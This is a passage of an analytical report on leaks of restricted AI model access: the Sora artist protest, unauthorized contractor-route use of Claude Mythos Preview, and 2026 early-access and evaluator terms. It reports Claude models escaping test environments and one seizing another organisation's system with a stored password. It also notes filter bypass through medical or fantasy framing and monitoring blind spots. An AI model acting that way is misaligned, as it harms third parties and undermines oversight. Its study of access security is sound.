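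TechCrunch found that the page had stopped working by 12:01 p.m. Eastern time on Tuesday, so it probably opened at around 9 a.m. TheWrap's *OpenAI's Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers* puts the leak late on Tuesday and the shutdown on Wednesday morning, which is almost certainly wrong.

The artists did not leak Sora's code or the model itself, although some news reports said they had. The only code on the page was for sending requests to OpenAI, and Sora's weights never left the company. About a month later, the account's Hugging Face profile, *PR Puppets*, listed one web application and no models or datasets. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, pointed out that a leak of the weights would have been much more damaging. OpenAI could end this leak by refusing further requests, which Meta could not do with LLaMA.

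Blaho found references in the page to preset visual styles and to several versions of Sora, including a "turbo" variant that the page was probably using.

The leak also gave the public a model whose safeguards OpenAI was still building. Red teamers had found, for example, that a medical or fantasy setting in a prompt weakened the filters against sexual content until the company added more protection. But most of the posted clips carried OpenAI's visible watermark, and the page seems to have accepted only text, so visitors could not animate a photograph of someone. The press reports don't describe any harmful videos. The harm was probably slight, since there were few videos and OpenAI's servers still processed every request.

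OpenAI told Goldman that it had "temporarily paused user access while we look into this". The artists said the pause applied to everyone in their program, and The Decoder reported the same. OpenAI would not confirm to The Verge that the leak was genuine, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Generator is Leaked Online by Angry Artists* (2024).

### About 20 people in a program of 300

Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest* cites the Washington Post as reporting that about 20 artists were behind the leak. Gizmodo's *Artists Stick It to ‘AI Overlords’ and Leak OpenAI’s Sora Video Generator* counted 16 named authors on the letter. The letter now lists 17 names, some of them duos or collectives, followed by "other anonymous Sora testers".

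Some of the people involved may not have been testers. Elwes writes that he and an anonymous "hacktivist" organised the letter, and his list of editors includes people who did not sign as Sora artists. He doesn't say how many of the group contributed credentials.

Twenty people would be about 7% of the program. Others may have agreed with them, but C21Media's *Sora testers leak text-to-video platform in protest, accuse OpenAI of ‘art washing’* notes that nobody knows how many.

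A public petition accompanying the letter had more than 600 signatures by the next day, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024). Since the program had only about 300 artists, at least half of the signers must have been outsiders. The signatures show that the complaint was popular, but they are weak evidence of what the testers thought.

Anjos defended the program, telling the Post that the protesters did not represent most of the artists in it, who were "excited about being involved" (Tech.co, *Artists Leak OpenAI Sora Model in Protest at “Unpaid Labor”*, 2024). He may well be right, since few others joined the protest publicly. But the other artists' silence is weak evidence that they were happy, because anyone with a complaint was presumably under the same non-disclosure agreement as Anjos, and breaking it with praise is usually safer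 than breaking it with criticism.

### Unpaid work, approval and "art washing"

The artists' first complaint was that hundreds of people were finding bugs, giving feedback and doing experimental work without pay for a company worth $150 billion. OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary, "with no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool".

The artists had complained that OpenAI got valuable work for nothing, not that it forced anyone to work, so the company's response did not address their complaint. A report OpenAI published two weeks later supports their claim that the work was valuable. The company used data from the artists' test to write prompts for its safety evaluations. Artists also explained how a visible watermark got in the way of their work, and OpenAI decided to let paying customers download videos without one.

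Testing could take a lot of effort. TechCrunch reports that the filmmaker Patrick Cederberg had to generate hundreds of clips to get a usable one because characters and objects kept changing during a video.

Whether the exchange was unfair depends partly on how much each artist valued the free access. Someone who wanted to make films with Sora may have thought it a good deal, while someone who mostly reported faults may not have. OpenAI could have avoided the argument cheaply, since paying 300 artists $1,000 each would have cost $300,000, about 0.0002% of the company's valuation.

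The second complaint was that OpenAI had to approve clips before artists could share them. OpenAI did not publicly deny this rule, and its statement about "no obligations" could be consistent with it if the company counted every unapproved clip as a confidential detail. A developer may reasonably want such a rule to keep a deceptive or offensive video from circulating, or to choose when the public first sees a new feature. But the rule also lets the developer hold back clips that make the product look bad. OpenAI's contracts with the GPT-2 partners had limited this power to safety grounds. Neither side mentioned a similar limit in the Sora agreement.

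The artists' third complaint was "art washing", meaning that OpenAI was using them to promote Sora as useful for art. There is good evidence that publicity was one purpose of the program, since OpenAI published films by testers in March 2024, including *Air Head* by the Toronto group Shy Kids. But if the artists meant that the program was only publicity, they went too far, because their feedback changed the product.

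Tim Boucher, an artist who works with AI and was not part of the protest, agreed with some of this but found the leak puzzling. In *Reply to Dear Corporate AI Overlords Letter*, Boucher (2024) pointed out that software companies routinely benefit from their users' unpaid labour and that inviting artists is obviously a form of advertising, and he asked why the protesters had signed up. He still wanted companies to pay artists and listen to their feedback.

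Boucher's question is a serious problem for the leakers, who had presumably accepted the terms. They could answer that they learned only after joining how strict the approval process was, which is plausible if the agreement was as vague as the spokesperson's summary. But they have not published the agreement or an example of a clip that OpenAI refused. The group declined to tell Artnet whether it feared repercussions or whether OpenAI had a legal right to stop it from sharing clips.

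Elwes later gave a justification that was not in the letter. He asked why OpenAI's intellectual property should be off limits to artists if theirs was not off limits to OpenAI. OpenAI says it trained Sora on public data, licensed material and its own datasets. In March 2024 its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had said she was not sure whether the data included YouTube videos. Elwes's question is a fair challenge to a company that expects others to respect its property, but it doesn't justify testers breaking their own promise or cutting off access for colleagues who had no part in the protest.

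Marc Rotenberg, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy in Washington, told Goldman the leak was "deeply ironic" because OpenAI had originally promised to share its research with everyone. The protesters recommended video tools that were already open, such as CogVideoX and Mochi 1, and asked for fair pay for artists who could not run them, but they did not ask OpenAI to publish Sora's weights.

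### What happened to the artists and to Sora

There is no public record of OpenAI suing any of the artists. Elwes writes that they had decided to "burn their tokens", giving up access to Sora and any future OpenAI program. If so, they had already accepted the most obvious penalty. Some may have suffered less visible consequences, such as losing invitations from other developers.

It is also unclear when the remaining artists got their access back. OpenAI called the pause temporary and reported that red teamers kept testing into December. The red teamers may have been exempt from the pause, or OpenAI may have restored their access within days.

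On 9 December, 13 days after the leak, OpenAI released Sora to paying ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) calls the public version Sora Turbo, so visitors to the artists' page had probably used something close to the finished product. Stable Diffusion and SDXL 0.9 had also leaked shortly before their releases. The artists may not have known Sora's release date, since they mentioned only a "possible public release" in their letter.

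Nothing suggests that OpenAI brought the launch forward because of the leak. The company had said earlier in the year that it would release Sora before 2025. In October its product chief, Kevin Weil, had blamed the wait on the need to improve the model, prevent impersonation and find enough computing power.

OpenAI also kept testing with outsiders. The Washington Times (2024) reports that selected reviewers and influencers had Sora before the December launch. One of them, Marques Brownlee, called its abilities "terrifying" as well as amazing, so OpenAI could tolerate a mixed review by then. After the launch, a small group of early testers tried a feature for making videos from pictures of real people, which the company considered too risky to release to everyone. OpenAI also began the rollout of its next version with limited invitations, according to its *Sora 2 System Card*.

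The new version came with an app in September 2025, and the app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that downloads had fallen 45% by January, and that OpenAI announced the end of Sora in March because it wanted the computing power for other work. A planned $1 billion investment by Disney, which had agreed to license its characters for Sora videos, also fell through. The website and app closed on 26 April 2026, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the API's end date.

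None of these reports connects the closure with the protest, but the closure does give some support to the artists' advice about open tools. OpenAI could set a date after which nobody outside the company can use Sora, while an artist who downloaded Mochi 1 in 2024 can keep using that copy.

### Why a protest is hard to screen for

The Sora protesters would have passed if a developer had screened applicants for carelessness with files or willingness to sell their access. They planned the leak together, apparently kept their credentials from visitors, and gave away access they could perhaps have sold.

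If OpenAI had screened out critics instead, it would have wrongly rejected far more people than it caught, because many artists hold critical opinions and keep their agreements. It would also have been left with testers who were unlikely to complain, which would have made the charge of art washing true. Anyone who looked up Elwes's career would have expected him to question the company's motives. He describes himself as a conceptual artist whose work aims to "reclaim and queer" AI systems, and he had worked with such systems for nearly a decade.

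The artists seem to have leaked Sora, rather than just leaving the program, because they wanted to change how OpenAI treated the whole group. An artist who only resented working for nothing could have stopped, as OpenAI's statement implied, but that would not have told the public anything. The non-disclosure agreement made it risky to criticise the program openly. Once the artists had decided to take that risk, opening Sora as well gained them far more attention than a letter alone would have. Journalists had been waiting since February to try the model, and most of the headlines were about the leak.

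Control of testers' speech therefore looks like a more direct cause of the leak than the lack of pay. According to Tech.co, the Post called the protest unusual because companies tightly control early feedback and testers rarely publish harsh criticism. A developer could let testers publicly criticise the program and describe the model's faults, while keeping technical details and unreleased features confidential. The developer would get some bad press before a launch, but unhappy testers could be heard without sharing credentials with strangers.

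This might not have prevented the Sora leak. Elwes objected to how AI companies obtain their training data, which no change to a test program's terms would have settled. Other signers may have cared mainly about pay. Some might have dropped out of the protest if OpenAI had met one or two of their demands, but one determined tester with a working credential could still have put up the page.

The formula that assumes recipients leak independently is of little use for a protest, because these artists discussed a shared grievance and encouraged one another. Adding 100 contented testers to such a program may hardly change the risk of a leak, but one unpopular rule can make all the testers more likely to leak at once.

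### Suspending everyone

OpenAI had a good reason to suspend the whole program on the first day. It could presumably have found the page's credential in its logs and disabled it, but another member of the group could have put up a second page with a different credential within minutes. The group had not named its members at first, and some were never named. Suspending everyone prevented a second page while the company investigated.

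The suspension also affected about 280 artists with no known part in the leak, or 14 of every 15 people in the program. Whether this would discourage future leaks depends on what a potential leaker wants.

A tester who likes having the model might expect to leak it anonymously. If OpenAI disables only the accounts it can trace, and has a 30% chance of tracing this one, the tester has a 30% chance of losing access. If it suspends everyone after any leak, the tester is certain to lose access, at least temporarily. If a developer announces a collective suspension policy beforehand, it can therefore deter even a tester it would fail to trace.

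Suspending access does not deter people who have already decided to give it up, and may even reward them. Several news outlets put OpenAI's decision to halt the program in their headlines, which made a protest by 20 people appear to have stopped a major product. Future protesters could conclude that a few credentials are enough to shut down a test of several hundred people.

Suspending all testers when one of them leaks might also lead them to watch one another. That could happen in a small laboratory, but it is much less likely among 300 artists in more than 60 countries, most of whom had probably never met.

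There is little evidence on whether the suspension made the other artists resent OpenAI. Anjos's reported comments were aimed at the protesters. Others may have blamed the company, but the non-disclosure agreement would have discouraged them from saying so. Most of them probably lost little from the pause, because Sora went on public sale within two weeks.

A long suspension would disrupt a safety evaluator's work more than an artist's. An evaluator with a week to test a model would lose almost half that time if someone else's leak led to a three-day suspension. A developer can limit the disruption by pausing everyone's access for a few hours, issuing new credentials to people it has no reason to suspect, and extending their deadlines.

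## Unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at breaking into computers to release to the public. It gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix security flaws in their own software. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small private group had been using the model since the day of the announcement. One member of the group worked for a company that evaluates models for Anthropic, and that company was not among the organisations Anthropic had announced.

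### Why Anthropic restricted the model

Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skill at security to its general skill at programming and reasoning, and did not build the model specifically for hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that within a few weeks the model found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

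Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start on finding such flaws. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs of models this capable. In June it wrote that no developer, including itself, had yet built strong enough safeguards, to its knowledge. The main protection in April was therefore restricting who could use the model. This made an access leak potentially much more serious than the Sora leak, during which OpenAI's filters still checked every request.

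Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months of June, so even a few weeks of unauthorized early access would have used up a noticeable part of the head start.

Some disputed Anthropic's description of the danger. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* points out that older models can find many of the same bugs, though more slowly. However, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it had used a preview of the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities. That is good evidence that Mythos is useful to defenders, but weaker evidence that it is useful to attackers, who have to turn a flaw into a working attack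 before anyone patches it.

### Who was in Project Glasswing

Anthropic called the program Project Glasswing and named eleven launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom and Apple; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the non-profit Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. News reports often gave the total as 40, including companies like Apple and Microsoft, but Anthropic later put the initial total at roughly 50.

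Partners could use the model through Anthropic's API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they did not need the weights. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for their use of the model. Many partners had already been using it for several weeks when the company announced the program.

The program grew fourfold in June. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, from industries such as power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) says about 200 groups had access from that day, which was probably a little early because each new organisation still had to meet Anthropic's security requirements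 before using the model. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* dates the figure of 200 to late May, before Anthropic had announced the expansion.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) cites reports that two government bodies, the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also had access in April, and that the Treasury wanted it. The launch announcement did not name any of the three as partners. It also left out the contractors who help Anthropic develop and test its models, who could use Mythos too.

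### What Bloomberg reported

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on 7 April and had used it regularly since. According to a longer extract published under the same title on Slashdot, a technology discussion site, the forum was a Discord channel whose members hunt for information about unreleased AI models. One member had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use some of its models and software for that work. The group combined this person's access with information from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to help train AI models.

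The group reportedly gave Mythos ordinary tasks, such as building simple websites, and sent it no prompts about cybersecurity. Bloomberg's source said this was because the members were interested in playing with new models, "not wreaking havoc with them", and wanted to avoid being noticed by Anthropic.

These reasons are compatible but not equally reassuring. People who have no interest in hacking will probably behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching, but those who avoid security prompts for fear of getting caught might start sending them once they feel safe.

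The second reason also suggests a weakness in monitoring a model only for dangerous requests. A developer that looks for attempts to write malware may catch an attacker but can easily miss an intruder who asks for a website. The contractor's access would have made the intruders even harder to notice, because evaluators try all sorts of prompts as part of their job, and a few extra people sending harmless ones through the same channel might look like normal work. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic had noticed anything before Bloomberg contacted it.

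The Mythos group reportedly still had access after two weeks because it kept that access secret among a few people, whereas the artists who leaked Sora put up a public page and lost access after about three hours. Keeping the group small also limited the harm, since a few users can do less than the thousands who downloaded LLaMA. There is no report of the group selling or sharing its access, or of anyone using it in an attack.

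### How much rests on one person

Bloomberg relied on documents it had seen and one unnamed person, who asked for anonymity out of fear of reprisal. The extract makes clear that this person was the group member with the contractor's access, and Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* interprets the story the same way. The source was therefore well placed to know how the group got in, but also had strong reasons to make the group's behaviour sound harmless.

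The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is fairly strong evidence that the group could use the model at that moment, because a live session with an unusually capable model is harder to fake than a screenshot. But it could not show what the group had done in the previous two weeks.

The extract cites only the source for several other claims, including the date the group first got access, its motive, how it combined the contractor's access with the Mercor information, and its avoidance of cybersecurity prompts. Anthropic could presumably check some of these claims against its logs, but it has not published any results.

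The source also claimed that the group had access to "a slew of other unreleased Anthropic AI models". This could be the most damaging part of the story, but it is among the least supported. No report names these models, says how capable they were, or describes a demonstration of one. The claim is plausible because a company that evaluates models for Anthropic might well have several at once, but it comes from only one participant.

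Some retellings added details that were not in the extract. Tom's Hardware wrote that the contractor's worker had opened the model to "colleagues", which suggests that people at one company shared it. The extract describes members of a Discord channel and doesn't suggest that they worked together. The title of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article says that the group "leaked" Mythos, which could suggest that the model's files were on the internet. None of the reports describes anyone taking the weights.

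It is also unclear whether the worker had permission to use Mythos itself. If so, the worker broke the rules by sharing it. If the permission covered only other models, the worker's own use of Mythos was already unauthorized before anyone else joined in. The second case seems more likely, because the group apparently needed the Mercor information to reach Mythos, and someone with approved access would not have needed it. The two cases might have quite different consequences under a contract or in court.

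### What Anthropic said

Anthropic told several outlets that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through "one of our ...". Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, adds that Anthropic works with a small number of vendors who help it develop models.

The company also said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the vendor's environment or affected its own systems. The news reports paraphrase this statement in slightly different words, but The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, SiliconANGLE and Slashdot all give the same meaning.

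Landymore, in *Rogue Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Dangerous New Mythos AI*, instead reports that Anthropic had found no evidence of any unauthorized access to Mythos. This is a serious mistake, because it presents a statement about how far the access went as a denial that it happened. Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied the access.

Even the correct version of Anthropic's statement is only modestly reassuring. Anthropic had just begun to investigate, and companies often find more as they continue. The statement is also consistent with most of what Bloomberg's source described. If the vendor's environment offered Mythos and several other unreleased models, the group could have used all of them without leaving it. Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* cites unnamed people who linked the activity to an outside development platform, separate from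 the API that Anthropic's customers use. This fits Anthropic's account but is no better sourced than the claims about the group.

### No published outcome

As of December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have published the result of its investigation. The contractor's name is not public, since Bloomberg withheld it for security reasons. There is no record that the worker, the contractor or the rest of the group were sued, dismissed or otherwise penalized.

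Anthropic very likely cut off the access, since it had strong reason to and could do so without recovering any files. But there seems to be no public confirmation of this, or of a date. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 23 April that the group still had the model, but he was relying on Bloomberg's article from two days earlier, so this may no longer have been true.

Anthropic's later publications deal with other matters. The June post on Glasswing told new partners they had to meet security requirements but did not mention the Discord group. Anthropic filed to go public in October. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the filing warned investors about hackers and about insiders who might misuse their access, including people who take a job under a false identity. Many companies give general warnings like this one, which would make sense even without the April case.

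Several incidents later in the year are easy to confuse with this one because they also involve Claude models, unauthorized access and outside companies, but in those cases the models themselves got into other people's computers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, first reported on 30 July, in which Claude models reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. In a fourth incident, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given a later model, Claude Mythos 5, internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions.

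NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that, according to the October filing, four models got out of their test environments in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One of them found a stored password and used it to take control of another organisation's system. The article does not mention the Discord group. It also reports that Anthropic had delayed training a new model to better protect its weights against theft, but nothing connects that decision with the events of April.

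In June, posts on social media claimed that Mythos had breached the National Security Agency's classified systems. IBTimes UK traced the posts to a remark by Senator Mark Warner, who was repeating what a general had told him about an authorised test. The agency had let the model attack government networks to see what it could do.

### Vendors as a second way in

Before it can announce a model, a developer needs outside contractors to rate the model's answers, write difficult questions for it and look for faults. These contractors need access to the model, or at least to an early version. Launch partners come later and get far more attention. Anthropic named its largest partners and described how it had chosen the rest, but such announcements seldom mention the vendors who work on models.

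The group reportedly got in through one of these vendors. If so, the list of approved partners left out some people who could reach the model, and the same leak could have happened however carefully Anthropic chose its 50 partners.

Mercor works with several leading AI developers, so a breach there can expose details about all of them. Tom's Hardware reports that hackers who breached Mercor allegedly took about 4 terabytes of data, including personal information about job applicants. Several class actions followed, and Meta paused its contracts with the company. The hackers got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor used and that another group had already compromised. Anthropic would have had little reason to look into LiteLLM when checking the security of its own contractors.

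The information from Mercor apparently became useful when someone combined it with the access their existing credential gave them. After a breach at one supplier, a developer therefore has to consider who among its other suppliers could use the leaked information. It also has to assume the details are known and make sure its access checks would still work.

Commentators disagreed about whom to blame. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* treats the case as a failure of the vendor's security as much as of Anthropic's control over its model. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, put more weight on how Anthropic had set up the release. He told SiliconANGLE that "access controls are a policy, not an architecture", apparently meaning that Anthropic relied on people to follow rules where it needed technical barriers.

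Who was at fault depends partly on facts that are not public. If the vendor ran the system that decided which worker could use which model, the vendor may be mostly at fault. If Anthropic ran it, and permission to evaluate one model was enough to open another, the fault is largely Anthropic's. Either way, the usual precaution is to give each worker access to named models for a named task and refuse everything else by default. This adds a short delay whenever someone needs another model, which is presumably why companies in a hurry skip it.

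The security requirements for new Glasswing partners would not have prevented a leak like this one unless Anthropic applied similar rules to its vendors, which it may have done without announcing it. In October it moved the partners into a new system of access tiers, but that system also covers organisations that apply to use the model, not those that Anthropic hires to work on it.

The Next Web also expected political consequences. Anthropic was then suing the US Department of Defense, which had blacklisted it as a risk to the military's supply chain, and the dispute was partly about whether the company could control its own AI. A group of hobbyists using its most restricted model was awkward to explain during the lawsuit, though later reports don't indicate that it affected the case.

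### Was a leak bound to happen?

David Lindner of Contrast Security thought that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that Anthropic had never vetted most of them. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that each addition to "this elite group" made a leak more likely.

His estimate of thousands is reasonable. Fifty organisations with 50 users each would make 2,500 people, and companies the size of Microsoft or JPMorganChase could easily have had more than 50. By the formula used above for LLaMA, if each of 2,500 people independently had a 0.1% chance of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak would be about 92%. With a 0.01% chance each, it would be about 22%. "Bound to happen" is therefore fair if Lindner is right about the number of people and each had about a 0.1% chance of leaking access, but too strong if the chance was closer to 0.01%.

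The reported route supports his argument less than it first seems to. It involved a worker at a contractor and apparently none of the thousands of people at the partner companies. Anthropic would have needed contractors even if it had admitted no partners. Many partners had also been using Mythos for weeks before 7 April without any publicly known leak, though one of them could have shared access quietly, as the Discord group did.

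The size of the program may have mattered less than one participant's interests. A member of a group that hunted for unreleased models also had a job that involved evaluating them. This may not be pure coincidence, since people who are fascinated by new models are likely to seek out such work and be good at it. Developers would lose some of their best evaluators if they rejected all such people, but they could ask them about these groups and give them access only to the models they are working on.

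The timing suggests that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos was another cause. According to the source, the group gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model and said that almost nobody could have it. Tim Mackey of the software security company Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing was "effectively a challenge", like a capture-the-flag contest for hackers. Such a restricted model would have appealed strongly to people who seek out unreleased models. But the name had been public since Anthropic's drafts leaked in March, so the group may have started looking for Mythos before the announcement and only succeeded that day.

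Lindner also said that companies need to limit which outside contractors can reach their most important systems, a point that fits the reported route much better. He added that if some random Discord forum could get in, "it's already been breached by China". There is no public evidence of such a breach. A foreign intelligence service has more money and skill than a group of hobbyists, but the hobbyists started with a member who had a legitimate job at a contractor, and a foreign service would first have to recruit such a person or steal a login. Such services do both, so it is sensible for Anthropic to plan for the possibility.

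## Who gets early access in 2026, and on what terms

By autumn 2026, Anthropic was no longer the only developer keeping its strongest model for selected users. On 30 September, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon and gave it only to cybersecurity specialists it had vetted. OpenAI had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra that month, but Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. Xataka (2026), a Spanish technology site, contrasts this with the years after ChatGPT's launch, when developers usually opened a model to everyone when they announced it.

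### Selected users and everyone else

Google runs the release of Argon through a program named Fairwind, according to Xataka, and plans to offer it to paying customers once it passes more safety tests. Google also volunteered early access to the US government. It said early testers had already used Argon to find a flaw in hospital software that exposed sensitive personal information. Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach", according to an AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

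Google says it designed Argon to refuse requests that would help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so a stranger using a tester's login would still face those refusals. A leaked login for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 could do more harm. Xataka reports that Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, but without Fable's extra safeguards on biology, cybersecurity and AI research. Anthropic sells Fable to the public, so an outsider with a Mythos login would mainly gain the ability to use the model without those safeguards.

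Xataka objects that outsiders cannot audit how the companies choose their users. Google published Argon's test results itself, and few independent researchers have the access needed to check them. Developers also have a competitive reason to restrict access. OpenAI had just broken up a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and it attributed the campaign partly to people linked to the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

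### The White House's trusted partners

The US government also began to influence who got a model early. In June it made Anthropic suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for almost three weeks under export controls, and it later set up a voluntary process for vetting the most powerful models before release. It has a "trusted partner" program, whose members get advanced models before the public. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* says membership may be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, but the criteria for joining were unclear to people outside the administration.

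One argument for keeping some of the criteria secret is that a published checklist would show an impostor what to fake. But without the criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether companies made the list because they protect their logins well or because they are important for other reasons. It is also unclear who would be responsible for a leak by a trusted partner. The developer could blame the government for approving the company, and the government could blame the developer for issuing the login.

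### Britain loses its early access, then gets it back

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, usually tests leading models before their release. It had no pre-release access to the models that Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September 2026. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to wait until US authorities had tested the models. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

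Nobody quoted in the reports mentioned leaks by British testers. The official's stated reason was about which government should see an American model first. Bloomberg had also reported that Anthropic did not share its latest version of Mythos with AISI or tell the institute why, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Security may have been part of the reason in either case, but there is no evidence that it was.

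The White House reversed its policy within three weeks. The Telegraph first reported the reversal on Sunday 11 October (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026), and the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed it the next day. NDTV Profit reports that he was very confident Britain could test the latest models. Asked how long the agreement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

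Government testers have had weak guarantees of access from the start. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test models before and after release, but the memorandums they signed were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). AISI's experience shows that an evaluator can lose access without doing anything wrong.

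### What OpenAI's evaluators sign

Private evaluators work under contracts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. The assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews their publications for confidentiality and accuracy before approving them. OpenAI offers every assessor payment, in money or free use of its models, but some decline it. OpenAI says payment never depends on the result.

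The contracts define confidential information broadly, to include unreleased models, everything those models produce, whatever the assessor creates by using them, and the terms of the contract itself. Assessors may still be barred from discussing a model after its release, because the definition includes unreleased "versions and snapshots" and assessors often test an early version that the public never gets. In one excerpt, some confidentiality duties end after two years, but not for trade secrets.

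These terms give OpenAI a remedy against an assessor who publishes a model's outputs or explains how to defeat its safeguards. They also let OpenAI stop an assessor from publishing a finding that is merely embarrassing. OpenAI says it tries to allow publication, and several evaluators have published reports after its review. Outsiders cannot tell how many reports OpenAI changed or blocked, because an assessor who disclosed that OpenAI had refused permission to publish might be breaking the contract.

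OpenAI gives some assessors models with fewer safeguards and lets some read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. It also offers "zero-data retention" where an evaluation needs it, meaning it does not keep the prompts and answers. This keeps an evaluator's secret test questions out of a later model's training data. But it also removes records that OpenAI could use to trace a leaked answer, though the company could presumably still count the requests from each API key.

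### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the internal tools that its own risk assessors use, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's staff may talk to the METR employees as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

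A model's architecture is its design, including its parts and how information passes between them. Anthropic said this information had a high risk of leaking, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times. The concern is reasonable because a person can pass on a design idea in one sentence, while copying a large model's weights takes hours and may leave traces in a log. Fingerprints don't help either, since an idea carries no mark to show who repeated it.

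METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can demand redactions, but only in narrow, predefined categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. These terms are much stronger than those for OpenAI's assessors in 2025, who needed written approval before publishing.

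METR was the only organisation with this level of access in October. Anthropic has two lower tiers of evaluator. Those in the middle tier get less information than METR but, like METR, can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Having only six people keeps the risk of a leak low. If each had a 0.1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 0.6%, by the formula used for LLaMA. But each of them can see far more than an ordinary tester, so a leak could reveal more.

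Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that big banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff, and that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Krell's company sells security services, but he is probably right that six people will miss things. Adding more would improve coverage but also increase the number of people Anthropic has to trust.

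An evaluator's income can also affect its independence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture at least $1 billion over five years in a deal that includes evaluating Anthropic's models, and that Anthropic said when announcing the deal that the money should come from pooled or government funds. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code. METR does not accept payment for risk assessments, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. A developer that disliked METR's findings could still withdraw the access METR needs for its work.

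### What OpenAI redacted

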